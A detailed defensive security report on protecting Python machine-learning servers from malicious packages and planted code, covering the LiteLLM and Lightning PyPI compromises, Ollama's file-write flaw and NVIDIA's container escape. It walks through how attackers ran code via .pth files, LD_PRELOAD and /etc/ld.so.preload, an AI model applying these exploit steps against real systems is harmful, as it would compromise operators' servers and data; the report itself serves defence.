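PyPI has two packages with nearly the same contents, `lightning` and `pytorch-lightning`. Costa and Snyk (2026) both found that only `lightning` was infected. But GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026), which reproduces the maintainers' advisory, lists the infection under `pytorch-lightning`, so a tool that matches advisories to installed packages by name could miss the infected one.

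Snyk put the downloads of `lightning` at 311,027 a day, or about 9,000 in 42 minutes. If the share of unpinned installs was the same as for LiteLLM, roughly 4,000 of those downloads fetched a malicious version. This crude estimate suggests far fewer affected installs than in the LiteLLM attack, because `lightning` is less popular and its malicious versions were available for less time.

The Python Developer Tooling Handbook lists a third such attack in the same six weeks. On 22 April, someone took over a maintainer's account at Xinference, a model-serving project, and added a credential stealer to the package's `__init__.py`.

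### Lock files and hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so changing the file changes the hash. A lock file lists the exact version of every package a program needs, including the packages those packages depend on, with a hash for each file. When an installer such as pip or uv installs from the lock file, it rejects any download whose hash differs.

PyPI recommends lock files and warns that the output of `pip freeze`, a common substitute, is not one, because it records versions without hashes.

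An operator with a lock file made before 24 March would have received an older LiteLLM throughout the attack. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it pins its dependencies. A lock file made before 30 April would have kept Lightning at 2.6.1. The file has to cover indirect dependencies, because other packages, such as agent frameworks, can bring in LiteLLM.

Hash checking doesn't protect an operator who refreshes the lock file while a malicious version is available. Somebody who did so at 11:00 on 24 March would have recorded the hash of version 1.82.8, and every later install from that lock file would have accepted the malware as the expected file. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the operator locked, but somebody still has to check that the file is safe before locking it.

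Pinning versions protected against the LiteLLM and Lightning attacks, and hashes added little, because the attackers published new versions instead of altering old ones. Hashes matter when someone substitutes a file under a name that the operator already trusts. That happened to PyTorch in December 2022. Its nightly test builds depended on a package called `torchtriton`, which PyTorch distributed from its own package site. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and pip installed that one instead. For several days at the end of the month, Linux users who installed the nightly build received the malicious package, which collected system details and private files, such as SSH keys, when a program imported it. PyTorch renamed the dependency. A lock file containing the genuine package's hash would have made pip reject the substitute.

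An attestation is a signed record of the source code and build process that produced a package. Costa found that Lightning's clean 2.6.1 release had no attestation either, so the lack of one in the malicious 2.6.3 would not have alerted anyone. The same company's torchmetrics package does have one. An installer that required attestations for Lightning would have blocked the attack, but also every legitimate release.

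The GitHub project had no release, tag or build run for 2.6.2 or 2.6.3, which was a warning sign. After LiteLLM was attacked, its maintainers made the same kind of check by comparing the contents of earlier releases with the source code on GitHub. This can reveal code that an attacker added during publishing, but not hostile code that an attacker slipped into the source.

### Waiting before adopting a release

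An installer can ignore releases younger than a set age. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown and uses three days as its example. The setting is `exclude-newer` in uv and `uploaded-prior-to` in pip. Version 26.0 of pip accepted only fixed dates, but PyPI announced that 26.1 would also accept relative ages such as "three days".

A three-day delay would have stopped both attacks with a wide margin, and a one-day delay would have stopped them too. A delay would also have protected the operator who refreshed a lock file during the attack, because the new lock file would not have included the malicious version. Of the controls here, a delay does the most for people who want recent versions and have no time to review them.

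A delay depends on somebody else finding the malware in time. The LiteLLM malware was discovered because a bug made its .pth file crash machines. Without the crashes, the theft could have gone on for longer, although nobody can tell whether it would have lasted three days. The Lightning case is more encouraging, because automated scanning at the security company Socket flagged the release within 18 minutes, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. Such scanners examine packages as they appear and don't rely on victims to notice a problem, so they would still work if every operator adopted a delay.

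The delay also postpones security fixes. PyPI advises operators to pair it with a scanner for known vulnerabilities, and notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two services that propose updates automatically, skip the delay for security fixes by default. Even without that exception, a three-day delay is short compared with the months many operators took to install the Transformers kernel-loading fix.

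### Private mirrors

A private mirror is an organisation's own package server, which its machines install from instead of PyPI. If staff approve each version before it is added, the mirror is an allowlist. Neither attack would then have got through unless somebody had approved a release within hours of its publication. Approving versions takes work, since a model server can depend on hundreds of packages.

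Many mirrors instead fetch whatever a machine asks for and store a copy. Such a mirror would have delivered the malicious versions as PyPI did, and might have kept delivering them after PyPI removed them. Pip could likewise reinstall the infected file from its local cache, so Endor Labs told victims to clear the cache before reinstalling Lightning.

A mirror has to replace PyPI completely. If machines use both, an outsider can upload a package to PyPI under the name of an internal one, which is how the fake `torchtriton` reached its victims.

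### Interpreter options

The option `-I` starts Python in isolated mode, in which it ignores environment variables that change its behaviour and leaves the script's own directory and the user's package directory off the search path. This prevents a stray file from taking the place of a real module, since Python uses the first match on the path. Isolated mode does not turn off the .pth files in the main site-packages directory, so `litellm_init.pth` would still have run.

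The stricter option `-S` turns off startup files, but it also leaves site-packages off the search path, so the program cannot find its installed packages until it adds the directory back. Python's documented function for this, `site.addsitedir`, also processes the startup files in that directory. To load the packages without the startup files, the program has to add the directory directly to `sys.path`.

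Running Python with `-S` would have protected a process that had LiteLLM 1.82.8 installed but never used it, though not one that ran the gateway, because `proxy_server.py` also contained the malware. The option would have made no difference for Lightning, which had no startup file. `-S` applies only to the interpreter started with it, so a child Python process started without it reads the startup files.

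Operators can get much of the same benefit by giving each service its own environment and installing only what that service needs. A package's startup file can affect only the environments where that package is installed.

### Import hooks

Python uses a list of objects called finders to locate each module that it has not yet loaded. An operator can create a module allowlist for the whole process by adding a finder to the front of the list and having it raise an error for any module outside an approved set.

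A list of approved module names would have admitted the malicious versions of both LiteLLM and Lightning. An operator who uses these packages has to approve their names, and the finder checks only a module's name, not whether its code has changed. The lines added to Lightning needed only standard library modules for handling files, threads and processes, which ordinary packages also need. They launched a program in a new Python process, where the operator's hook did not exist unless a startup file installed it there too.

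Operators who want a hook in every process tend to install it through `sitecustomize`, which Python imports after it has run the lines in .pth files. The malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran from a .pth file, so it would have started before the hook.

The control is more useful against modules that nobody meant to load. A tight list would block code in a model repository from importing an unusual package, or a pickle file from loading a module the service never uses. Step 1 of the import process limits this protection, because Python does not consult the finders for a module that the process has already loaded. In practice, the process will have loaded the `os` module, which can run shell commands, long before any model arrives.

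### Audit hooks

Python has had audit hooks, specified in PEP 578, since version 3.8. An audit hook is a registered function that the interpreter calls just before certain operations, including importing a module, opening a file, starting a program and connecting to the network. The function receives the operation's name and details, and can record them or stop the operation by raising an error. Audit hooks therefore cover more than import hooks, which act only on module imports.

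A hook that forbade new processes, registered before Lightning 2.6.2 was imported, would have stopped the malware from launching its second program. The interpreter calls such hooks before it starts a process. But training and serving programs start processes too. Lightning's malware began by launching Python with a script, much as a framework does to create worker processes, so a hook that permits workers must also check the script's location. A hook that only kept a log would have let the theft proceed but left a clear record of it.

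Against LiteLLM 1.82.8, the hook would have worked only if it had been registered before Python read the startup files. Python code cannot do this reliably, because .pth files run in alphabetical order and the malicious one may run before the one that registers the hook. The operator needs a C launcher that registers the hook before starting the interpreter, and few teams will build one.

### Why Python cannot confine Python

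Better rules would not protect either kind of hook from other Python code in the process, because all of that code shares the same memory and objects, including the objects that enforce the rules. The list of finders is an ordinary Python list, so any module can delete an entry from it. Python provides no function for removing an audit hook, but a module can overwrite the interpreter's memory using `ctypes`, the standard module for calling compiled code.

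Jinja's sandbox checks attribute lookups in templates, but Python does not check them in ordinary modules, and packages such as NumPy and PyTorch depend on unrestricted lookups. Forbidding `ctypes` and similar features would break much of the software a model process needs, and compiled libraries could still bypass the interpreter.

Hooks are still useful for monitoring, and they can stop malware whose author did not expect them. A boundary that has to hold against a prepared attacker must be outside the interpreter, either in the kernel's checks on files and scripts or in a sandbox that restricts the process's network access.

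### Startup files in Python 3.15

Warsaw proposed PEP 829 on 31 March 2026, a week after the LiteLLM attack, and cited recent attacks through .pth files as one reason for it. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 829?* (2026) dates its acceptance to 24 April. The PEP took effect in Python 3.15, released in October.

With the change, .pth files still extend the search path, but startup code moves to .start files, which name each function in the form `package.module:function`. After Python has read all the .pth files and extended the search path, it imports each function's module and calls the function without arguments.

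Import lines in .pth files lose their effect gradually:

| Python version | What happens to import lines |
|---|---|
| 3.15 to 3.17 | They run, unless a .start file with the same name exists. Python mentions them only in verbose mode |
| 3.18 and 3.19 | Python ignores them silently |
| 3.20 onwards | Python ignores them and prints a warning |

The two silent versions are for packages that also support older Pythons. Those packages must keep the old lines for some years, and in the discussion of *PEP 829* the developers wanted to avoid warnings that users could do nothing about.

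Warsaw argues that the new format makes startup code easier to audit. A list of the files in site-packages shows, by their .start endings, which packages run code at startup, whereas a .pth file has to be opened and read. One participant in the discussion of *PEP 829* made a similar point about scanners, which would no longer have to recognise every way of disguising an import line. The code sits in a normal module, where reviewers and tools normally look. Auditors will get the full benefit only when Python stops running import lines in .pth files.

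Python's elected Steering Council accepted *PEP 829* in the proposal's discussion and asked for plainer wording on security. It wanted the text to acknowledge that the overall threat of a malicious installed package running code at startup "is unchanged". The council saw the real gain as making such code a visible entry point instead of a string passed to `exec()`.

The LiteLLM attack shows what the council meant. The .pth file from LiteLLM 1.82.8 would still run on Python 3.15, with no message unless the user had asked for verbose output. It would do nothing on Python 3.18, but the attacker could have run the same malicious code by shipping a .start file that named a function in LiteLLM's own code.

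The redesign leaves room for an allowlist. Python 3.15 collects the entries from all startup files before it acts on them, and Warsaw suggests that a later version could apply an operator's policy at that point, for instance by permitting startup code only from named packages. No such policy exists yet, but an operator who builds system images can list the .start files and the import lines in .pth files at build time and reject an image that contains an unfamiliar one. That check would have caught `litellm_init.pth` if the build had searched for it with a non-Python tool or with Python's `-S` option, because an ordinary Python script would have run the malware as it started.

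## Shared libraries and the dynamic linker

A Python process runs compiled code before the interpreter reads its first startup file. The interpreter is a compiled program that depends on shared libraries, so a hostile library loaded at this stage runs before any Python option or hook takes effect.

### Where a process gets its compiled code

When an operator starts a program on Linux, the dynamic linker usually runs first. It reads the list of needed libraries in the program's file, loads each one, does the same for the libraries that those need, and then starts the program. *ld.so(8)*, the manual page for the Linux linker, explains how it finds each file. If an entry in the list contains a slash, it is a path, and the linker opens that file. Most entries are bare names, and for those the linker takes the first match in these places:

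1. Directories recorded in the program or library itself under a tag called RPATH, unless the file also has the newer RUNPATH tag.
2. Directories in the environment variable `LD_LIBRARY_PATH`.
3. Directories under the RUNPATH tag. These apply only to the libraries that the file needs directly.
4. A cache file, `/etc/ld.so.cache`, which lists libraries from the system's configured directories.
5. The system directories `/lib` and `/usr/lib`.

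Anyone who can write to a directory that the dynamic linker searches early can substitute their own file for a library in a later directory. A stray colon in `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` can have a similar effect because it creates an empty entry, which the linker treats as the current working directory. The program may then load libraries from whatever folder it started in.

RPATH and RUNPATH directories can be relative to the file that contains them. Python packages use this to ship libraries in their own folders, so a process can end up with a second copy of OpenSSL.

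Programs also load libraries while they run, by passing a name or path to the function `dlopen`. The linker then applies the same rules. Python calls `dlopen` when a script imports a package with compiled parts, so `import torch` loads PyTorch's compiled core and the libraries it depends on.

Two preload mechanisms add libraries to a program that are not among its own dependencies. The environment variable `LD_PRELOAD` lists libraries for the linker to load before all others, and child processes normally inherit it. The file `/etc/ld.so.preload` does the same for every dynamically linked program on the system, or in the container if the file is inside one. Preloaded libraries can replace functions in the libraries that load after them. Developers use this for debugging, and operators of model servers sometimes use it to swap in a faster memory allocator. The manual describes the system-wide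 file as an emergency remedy that is usually undesirable.

The linker has a partial defence called secure-execution mode, which applies when a program gets more rights than the user who started it or when a kernel security module turns it on. In this mode the linker ignores `LD_LIBRARY_PATH`, accepts almost nothing from `LD_PRELOAD`, and removes both variables before the program can read them. The mode does not normally apply when one root process starts another, because the second gains no rights. It also does not restrict the preload file, because it covers only environment variables.

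### Initialisation code

A library's author can mark functions as initialisers. The linker runs them as soon as it has loaded the library, before the program starts or before `dlopen` returns. Libraries use initialisers for tasks such as preparing memory or detecting what the processor can do.

In *NVIDIA Container Escape CVE 2025-23266 (aka NVIDIAEscape)*, the blogger kidbomb built a library whose only function was an initialiser that created a file. Loading the library created the file, although no program called the function. Loading a library therefore runs its code, as importing a Python module does, so a control has to act before the linker opens the library.

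### Libraries that machine-learning software loads

An NVIDIA GPU driver has one part in the operating-system kernel and another in shared libraries such as `libcuda.so`, and the two must match. The builder of a container image cannot know which driver the machine will have, so the image cannot include the right libraries. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs, adds the machine's own driver libraries to each container as it starts. Since version 1.16.0, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, it has also given their directory higher priority in the linker's configuration, so that the linker loads them instead of any copies in the image.

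Researchers also write custom operators (calculations that a framework does not include) in C++ or GPU code for speed. They compile the operators into a shared library, which the framework loads. In PyTorch and TensorFlow, the library's initialisers register the new operators. ONNX Runtime, which runs models in the ONNX exchange format, instead calls a registration function with an agreed name after loading the library, but the initialisers still run first.

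Inference servers load whole backends this way, each with the code for one kind of hardware or model. The interfaces differ in how they choose the file:

| Interface | What determines the library | What the caller can restrict |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, `torch.ops.load_library` | A path from the calling code | The exact file; PyTorch has no list of approved directories |
| PyTorch device backends | Installed packages that register as a backend | All or nothing, through the variable `TORCH_DEVICE_BACKEND_AUTOLOAD` |
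| TensorFlow, `tf.load_op_library` | A path from the calling code | The exact file; the related `tf.load_library` also accepts a folder and loads the libraries in it |
| TensorFlow device plug-ins | The contents of a `tensorflow-plugins` folder in site-packages | Only what gets into the folder |
| ONNX Runtime custom operators | A path or bare name from the calling code | The exact file, if the caller gives a full path |
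| llama.cpp backends | Matching file names in the program's directory and the current directory, plus a path in an environment variable | A program that embeds llama.cpp can choose one directory to search |
| Triton, NVIDIA's inference server | A backend name in the model's settings | The folder of shared backends |

When the calling code supplies a library's path, the developer can restrict loading with a few lines that check the path against an approved set. Restriction is harder when a library loads because it is in a certain folder. For instance, starting llama.cpp in a folder of untrusted downloads could load a library that somebody put there with a name llama.cpp looks for.

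Triton gives the model's supplier the most influence over which libraries are loaded. It has long searched the model's own directory for the backend before the shared folder, so whoever fills that directory can supply compiled code even if the weights are in safetensors format. In the other interfaces, a model's weights and settings cannot name a library, although remote code can call any of these interfaces.

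vLLM's hardware backends are Python packages, and the operator can restrict them by name, like its other plugins. None of these interfaces checks whether a library's contents have changed.

### Ollama: a file-writing flaw becomes code execution

Ollama is an open-source program for downloading and running language models. Its server accepts network requests and does not require authentication by default. *Probllama*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes CVE-2024-37032, a flaw that Wiz researchers found in Ollama in May 2024.

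Ollama downloads a model as several files and a manifest listing their hashes. The server used each hash in the file name when it saved the download, but did not check that the value was really a hash. Anyone who could send requests to the server could tell it to fetch a model from their own registry, with a manifest that contained a file path instead of a hash. The server then wrote the downloaded file to that path. The same missing check let an attacker read files from the server.

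Writing a file does not run it, so the researchers used the dynamic linker to run their code. They used the flaw to save a shared library on the server and put its name in `/etc/ld.so.preload`. Ollama starts a new process when it answers a chat request, and the linker loaded the library into that process.

The attack was straightforward in Ollama's official Docker image because the server ran as root, could write to the preload file, and accepted connections from any network address. The default Linux installation accepts connections only from the same machine, which makes a remote attack much harder.

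The flaw affected every version before 0.1.34. Ollama's developers committed a fix about four hours after Wiz reported the problem, and released it three days later, on 8 May 2024.

Wiz reported more than 1,000 Ollama servers exposed to the internet in June 2024, many of them still vulnerable. NewMaxx (2026) cites an estimate by the security company Cyera of about 300,000 exposed servers in May 2026, in connection with a different flaw. Wiz and Cyera may have counted differently, and Cyera's estimate does not include how many servers still run a version from before the 2024 fix.

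There is little evidence of real attacks. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-37032* (2024) marks the flaw as exploited and dates its entry in VulnCheck's list of known exploited vulnerabilities to 22 August 2024, but describes no attack or victim. Attacking an old server has since become easier. Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap-Up 02/27/2026* (2026) announced that Metasploit, a widely used security testing toolkit, had a ready-made module for the flaw.

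Two companies that run decoy servers have seen outsiders probing the download function where the attack starts. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports requests between October 2025 and January 2026 that tried to make Ollama servers contact outside addresses, including 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. GreyNoise thinks the senders were probably security researchers or bug hunters. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* reports a few dozen similar requests in March and April 2026. Zenity was more suspicious because other security services had flagged the source addresses as malicious, but it still classed the activity as reconnaissance. Neither company reports that anyone planted a library.

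Tenable's *CVE-2024-7773* (2025) describes a separate flaw in Ollama 0.1.37, which already included the fix for the hash check. The server unpacked ZIP archives without checking the file names inside them, so an attacker could again write anywhere on the disk and run code by planting a shared library.

### NVIDIA's Container Toolkit: an inherited variable

The flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, involved the other preload mechanism, the `LD_PRELOAD` environment variable. The toolkit prepares each container using hooks, which are programs that run at set points in a container's life. One kind of hook runs as root on the host, the machine underneath the container, but its working directory is the container's file system. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that this hook also received the environment variables set in the container image. If the image set `LD_PRELOAD` to a library it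 contained, the linker loaded that library into the hook, and the library's code ran as root on the host.

An attacker needed only a container image with three lines of build instructions and a malicious library. The danger was greatest for cloud services that run different customers' containers on the same GPU machines, because one customer could reach the others' data and models.

The toolkit did not specify an environment for the hook. Runc, the program that Docker normally uses to create containers, started the hook, and *CVE-2025-23266*, by kidbomb, traces how the hook inherited the container's variables. Runc versions up to 1.2.6 copied those variables into runc's own environment. Runc is written in Go, whose standard function for starting a program passes on the parent's environment if the caller specifies none.

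The developers of runc had discussed this a year before. In June 2024, lifubang (2024) pointed out that an unspecified environment should be empty under the container specification, and proposed passing hooks a dummy value to stop the leak. The same month, kolyshkin (2024) proposed a different change, mainly to make runc faster when a container has thousands of variables. By no longer copying the variables, it cut the time in a benchmark from 61.5 to 21.9 milliseconds. kolyshkin also mentioned `LD_PRELOAD` among the possible "ugly side effects" of copying them. The runc project merged kolyshkin's change in January 2025, four months before Wiz reported the toolkit flaw to NVIDIA. When kidbomb tested runc 1.3.1, the leak was gone, but Ubuntu was still shipping 1.2.5.

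The vulnerable hook was partly the result of an earlier security fix. NVIDIA supplies compatibility libraries that let a container built for a newer version of CUDA, its GPU programming platform, run on an older driver. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that the fix for a previous flaw stopped the toolkit from putting these libraries on the container's default library path. Containers that needed them could then fail, so version 1.17.5 restored the feature through a dedicated hook, which was one of those that inherited the variable.

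GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) lists the toolkit as vulnerable up to version 1.17.7. In versions before 1.17.5, the flaw affected only installations using the Container Device Interface, a standard way of describing hardware to containers. NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters, was vulnerable up to 25.3.0. Wiz gives 25.3.1 as the last vulnerable version, but NVIDIA's figure of 25.3.0 is more likely to be right because NVIDIA recommended 25.3.1 as the fix.

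Toolkit 1.17.8 gives every hook an explicit environment containing a single harmless variable, so Go does not pass on any others. The release notes list this only as a new debugging variable, so readers would not have recognised it as a security fix. Operators who could not update could turn off the compatibility hook.

SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* reports Wiz's estimate that 37% of cloud environments could be vulnerable, based on an analysis of more than 100,000. Attackers could probably have reached a smaller share, because they had to get their own image to run and the host needed an older runc. On toolkit 1.17.7, kidbomb also had to change a setting before the attack worked.

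The public accounts describe only research. Wiz's team demonstrated the attack at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, in May 2025, and NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation on 18 July, but Wiz had published the details only the day before, so this is little evidence about what happened later.

### Which controls would have helped

| Control | Ollama | NVIDIA Container Toolkit |
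|---|---|---|
| Clearing inherited variables | No effect | Stops the attack |
| Absolute library paths | No effect | No effect |
| Root-owned directories | No effect if the server runs as root | No effect |
| Read-only directories | Stops the published attack | No effect |
| Running without root | Stops the published attack | No effect if only the container's own program lacks root |
| No-execute mounts | Stops the attack if they cover every writable directory | Impractical |
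| Plug-in allowlists | No effect | No effect |

Clearing the environment works best with an allowlist, where a launcher starts the process with only the variables it needs, as NVIDIA's fix does. Deleting only `LD_PRELOAD` would leave gaps, because `LD_AUDIT`, which developers use to monitor the linker, also makes it load extra libraries, and `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` can redirect ordinary ones. Some model servers need a library path or a preloaded memory allocator, which the operator has to set explicitly. Similarly, a patch by Schauer (2025), in *config*, to Proxmox, a platform for running containers and virtual machines, lets hooks have different variables from the container.

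Clearing the variable worked whatever the container held. Making the host's library directories read-only would not have stopped the attack, because the malicious library was in the attacker's own image. Running the container's program as an ordinary user would not have helped either, because the hook still ran on the host as root. Running the whole container system without root would have limited the attacker to that system's rights. Wiz recommends a stronger barrier between customers, such as virtual machines, in addition to containers.

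For Ollama, the simplest protection is a read-only system directory. Root ownership normally keeps other users from changing `/etc`, but the server in the Docker image ran as root. If the operator mounts the container's file system as read-only and leaves only the model folder writable, the server can download models but cannot change the preload file. An attacker could still overwrite stored models.

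Running the server as an ordinary user also protects `/etc/ld.so.preload`, but the guarantee is weaker because that user can still write to other files that run code, such as Python startup files in a home folder. Wiz says it also has an exploit that works without root and relies on the file-reading flaw, but it has not published it.

A no-execute mount is a file system from which the kernel will not run programs or map files as executable code. The linker has to map a library as executable code to load it, so it cannot load one from such a mount. Making only Ollama's model folder no-execute would not have stopped the researchers, who saved their library in a different folder. Making every file system either no-execute or read-only would leave an attacker with only the libraries already on the machine. Kernel rules that accept only signed or unmodified files can also reject a planted library.

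Model weights are data, so making the model folder non-executable causes little disruption. This is harder for compile caches because PyTorch's compiler, for example, can write shared libraries to a temporary folder and load them from there. In the NVIDIA case, the library was in the container's main file system, and making that non-executable would stop the container from starting its own program.

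Absolute paths protect against an attacker who puts a file in an earlier directory of the search order. This protection is limited, because if a library opened by its full path needs other libraries, the linker usually still searches for those by name. Absolute paths don't prevent preloading, since neither preload mechanism depends on how a program refers to its libraries, and NVIDIA's hook already had an absolute path to the program it ran.

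Plug-in allowlists failed in both cases because no framework's loading function handled the hostile library. They are still worth having for interfaces that load whatever is in a folder, but their protection depends on who can write to the approved files. If the server had permission to write there, an attacker with a flaw like Ollama's could overwrite an approved plug-in without changing its name. Checking the file's hash before loading would detect this, provided the file could not change between the check and the load.

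## Operating-system rules on what may execute

An attacker who already controls a program can skip any hash check the program makes before loading a library. The Linux kernel can enforce a rule more reliably, because a program needs the kernel's permission to start another program or run new machine code.

Programs use system calls to run and load code. `execve` and its newer variant `execveat` start a program. `mmap` maps a file into memory, and the dynamic linker uses it to load libraries. `mprotect` changes permissions on memory a program already has, for example to make that memory executable.

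### How the kernel recognises approved code

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), part of the Linux kernel, identifies a file by a hash of its contents. Its measurement function logs the hash as a record of what the machine used, but doesn't block anything. Its appraisal function compares the hash with a reference value in the file's metadata and refuses the file if they differ. The administrator sets a policy for when these functions run, which commonly covers `execve` and executable `mmap` calls and can also cover ordinary reads.

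The reference value that the kernel checks a file against should be signed. If the policy accepts an unsigned hash, the kernel may record a new one whenever a permitted program writes the file, so a planted library can pass the check.

Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE) ignores a file's name and asks where the file comes from. Microsoft developed it for production systems such as Azure Boost, part of its cloud infrastructure, and Linux has included it since version 6.12. IPE decides at `execve`, `execveat`, `mmap` and `mprotect`. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, its rules can recognise three origins:

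- the temporary file system from which the machine boots
- a disk volume with dm-verity protection, by its root hash or by a valid signature on that hash
- a single file with fs-verity protection, by its hash or signature

dm-verity is a kernel feature for read-only disks. The builder of a disk image hashes every block, then hashes the hashes, and so on up to a single root hash. The kernel checks each block against this tree as it reads it, so one signature on the root hash covers the whole disk. fs-verity does the same for one file.

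A short IPE policy can refuse all execution by default and permit it only from signed volumes. Administrators must also sign the policy, so root access alone does not let an attacker load a permissive one. A version number prevents a return to an older policy, but the kernel does not keep that number across reboots, so an old signed policy would load again for a short period after each reboot.

The Linux kernel's developer documentation explains why IPE's developers chose dm-verity over IMA for their first system. A hostile storage device could return the correct contents while IMA computes a file's hash, then different contents when the program later reads the same pages. dm-verity checks the data each time it is read from disk, so it would detect the altered contents. It also checks only the blocks that a program uses, while IMA has to read the entire file first. However, changing one library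 under dm-verity requires building and signing a new image, whereas IMA lets an administrator replace and sign a single file.

File-access policy daemons, of which the best known is Red Hat Enterprise Linux's fapolicyd, run outside the kernel. The kernel pauses each attempt to open or execute a file until the daemon allows or denies it. The daemon checks the file against a list of trusted files, which it builds mainly from the package manager's records. By default, only the path has to match, but administrators can turn on integrity checks that also require the size or hash to match. An attacker with root access can stop the daemon, which makes it weaker than a rule inside the kernel.

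### A library, a Python file and new machine code

Suppose a model server runs from a signed, read-only disk image and has one writable directory for downloads. An attacker exploiting a flaw like Ollama's writes a compiled library and a Python file there and gets the server to load both. The server also compiles a model, which produces new CPU and GPU code in memory.

| What the server loads | IMA, with signatures required for programs and libraries | IPE, with only the signed image permitted | fapolicyd, with untrusted files refused |
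|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled library | Refuses at `mmap` | Refuses at `mmap` | Refuses when the linker opens the file |
| Python file | Permits | Permits | Refuses at opening, if it recognises the file as Python |
| New CPU code in memory | Permits | Refuses at `mmap` or `mprotect` | Permits |
| New GPU code in memory | Permits | Permits | Permits |

All three stop the library, because the linker has to open it and map it as executable code. The same rule would have stopped the published Ollama attack, whichever folder the researchers had used. It could also have helped against the NVIDIA toolkit flaw, where the library was in the attacker's own container image. Containers share the host's kernel, and SoCal Linux Expo's *Towards improving code integrity on Linux* describes a setup in which one IPE policy covers the host and all its containers. In that setup, the kernel would refuse a library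 from an image without a trusted signature, even in a process running as root.

The Python file passes IMA and IPE because the kernel receives only a request from Python, an approved program, to read the file, not to execute it. The kernel checks the file if somebody starts it directly as `./helper.py`, because that goes through `execve`, but not if it is run with `python helper.py` or loaded with `import helper`.

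IMA can appraise reads, but a policy cannot require signatures on every file a server reads, because logs and downloads are unsigned. The policy must therefore select files by some criterion, such as a security label, which a file newly created by an attacker may lack. fapolicyd selects files by type, which it infers from their contents, so a script that resembles plain text might get through.

CPU code generated at runtime has no file behind it, so IMA has nothing to hash. IPE still receives the request to make memory executable, but its tests all concern files, so they fail and the policy's default applies. If that default is to deny, it stops attackers who inject machine code into the process, but also every legitimate compiler that generates code in memory.

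None of the three covers GPU code, because the server passes it to the GPU driver as data, much as it passes the weights, and the CPU never executes it. GPU code cannot make system calls, but it can alter weights and results in the GPU's memory.

None of these rules checks whether approved code is harmless. As with lock files, an operator who built an image while the infected LiteLLM was on PyPI could have approved the malware with the rest of the image. The kernel documentation excludes such cases from IPE's threat model, along with malicious developers who hold a signing key.

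### Asking the kernel about scripts

Linux 6.14 added a flag, `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`, that lets interpreters check scripts against the kernel's execution rules. With this flag, `execveat` reports whether the kernel would allow a file to execute, without running it. The result reflects whatever rules the machine has, including IMA, IPE, no-execute mounts and the file's own permissions. An interpreter such as Python that makes this call before it reads a script gets the same answer as if a user had started the script directly.

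The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) says interpreters should check every file containing what they treat as executable code. For Python, that means scripts, imported modules and cached bytecode, and arguably .pth files with import lines. The interpreter should check the file it has already opened instead of the path, because an attacker could put a different file at that path after the check.

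Two settings, called secure bits, determine whether the interpreter must follow the decision. `SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE` applies to files, and `SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE` applies to commands that a user types or passes as text, such as `python -c`.

| Restrict files | Deny interactive commands | What the interpreter does | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Runs everything, but still makes the check so that administrators can log the results | Ordinary systems, and preparing for a stricter mode |
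| On | Off | Refuses files that fail the check | Sessions of trusted users |
| Off | On | Runs any file, but refuses typed commands | Services that verify scripts by other means and whose file permissions are not ready |
| On | On | Refuses both | Services that run only approved scripts |

A process needs no special rights to turn the bits on, and it can lock them so that neither it nor its child processes can turn them off.

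The last row would be a strong control for a model server. The flaws in vLLM, Transformers and Diffusers that imported a publisher's code against the operator's wishes all ended with Python opening a downloaded file. If Python made the check and the kernel approved only files from the signed image, those imports would fail, no matter how the file's name had reached the import function. The check would not have stopped the Hydra and Jinja attacks, because in those a library turned a string into code without any Python file.

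*Add EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE and EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE securebits* (Salaün, 2024) explains that the kernel does not enforce these bits but relies on interpreters to restrict themselves. A hostile parent process could run its own malicious code or install a filter that hides the bits from the interpreter, so the mechanism makes sense only if the process and all its parents are trustworthy. A malicious pickle file that is already running Python code could likewise download more code and pass it to `exec()` as a string.

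As of late 2026, standard Python does not appear to use the check. A user proposed adding it in a thread on Python's developer forum, *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, and reported that the only other activity they could find was an open issue for Perl. A participant replied that adding such functions to standard Python was not "on the table currently", because people would expect complete protection and the project does not have the staff to promise that. The same participant suggested building a modified interpreter that registers an audit hook before startup. An organisation could make that hook call `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`, but it would then have to maintain its own version of Python.

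The kernel developers also ask the dynamic linker to check every library, including preloaded ones. The linker in the GNU C Library, which most Linux distributions use, does not appear to do so. This omission matters less than Python's, because mapping a library already triggers IMA and IPE. It matters most on machines that rely on file permissions, since a program needs only read permission to map a library.

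Even if an interpreter makes the check, the file could change before the interpreter reads it. When the kernel starts a script directly, it prevents other programs from opening the file for writing while the script runs, but it does not do this when an interpreter checks a file and then reads it. *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)* is a proposed kernel patch that would let interpreters request this protection. Scripts on a read-only image do not need it because nobody can rewrite them.

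### The conflict with just-in-time compilation

PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, records a model's calculations and generates faster code for them. For NVIDIA GPUs, it usually writes small programs in the Triton language (unrelated to NVIDIA's Triton server), and Triton's compiler turns them into GPU instructions. For CPUs, it writes C++ code, runs an ordinary compiler on it, and loads the resulting shared library from a writable directory.

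Some libraries generate machine code even if nobody has asked for compilation. oneDNN, which PyTorch uses for many CPU calculations, writes routines into memory to suit the processor and data size. Python's `ctypes` module uses the libffi library, which in versions before 3.4.2 creates small pieces of executable code in memory when compiled code needs to call back into Python.

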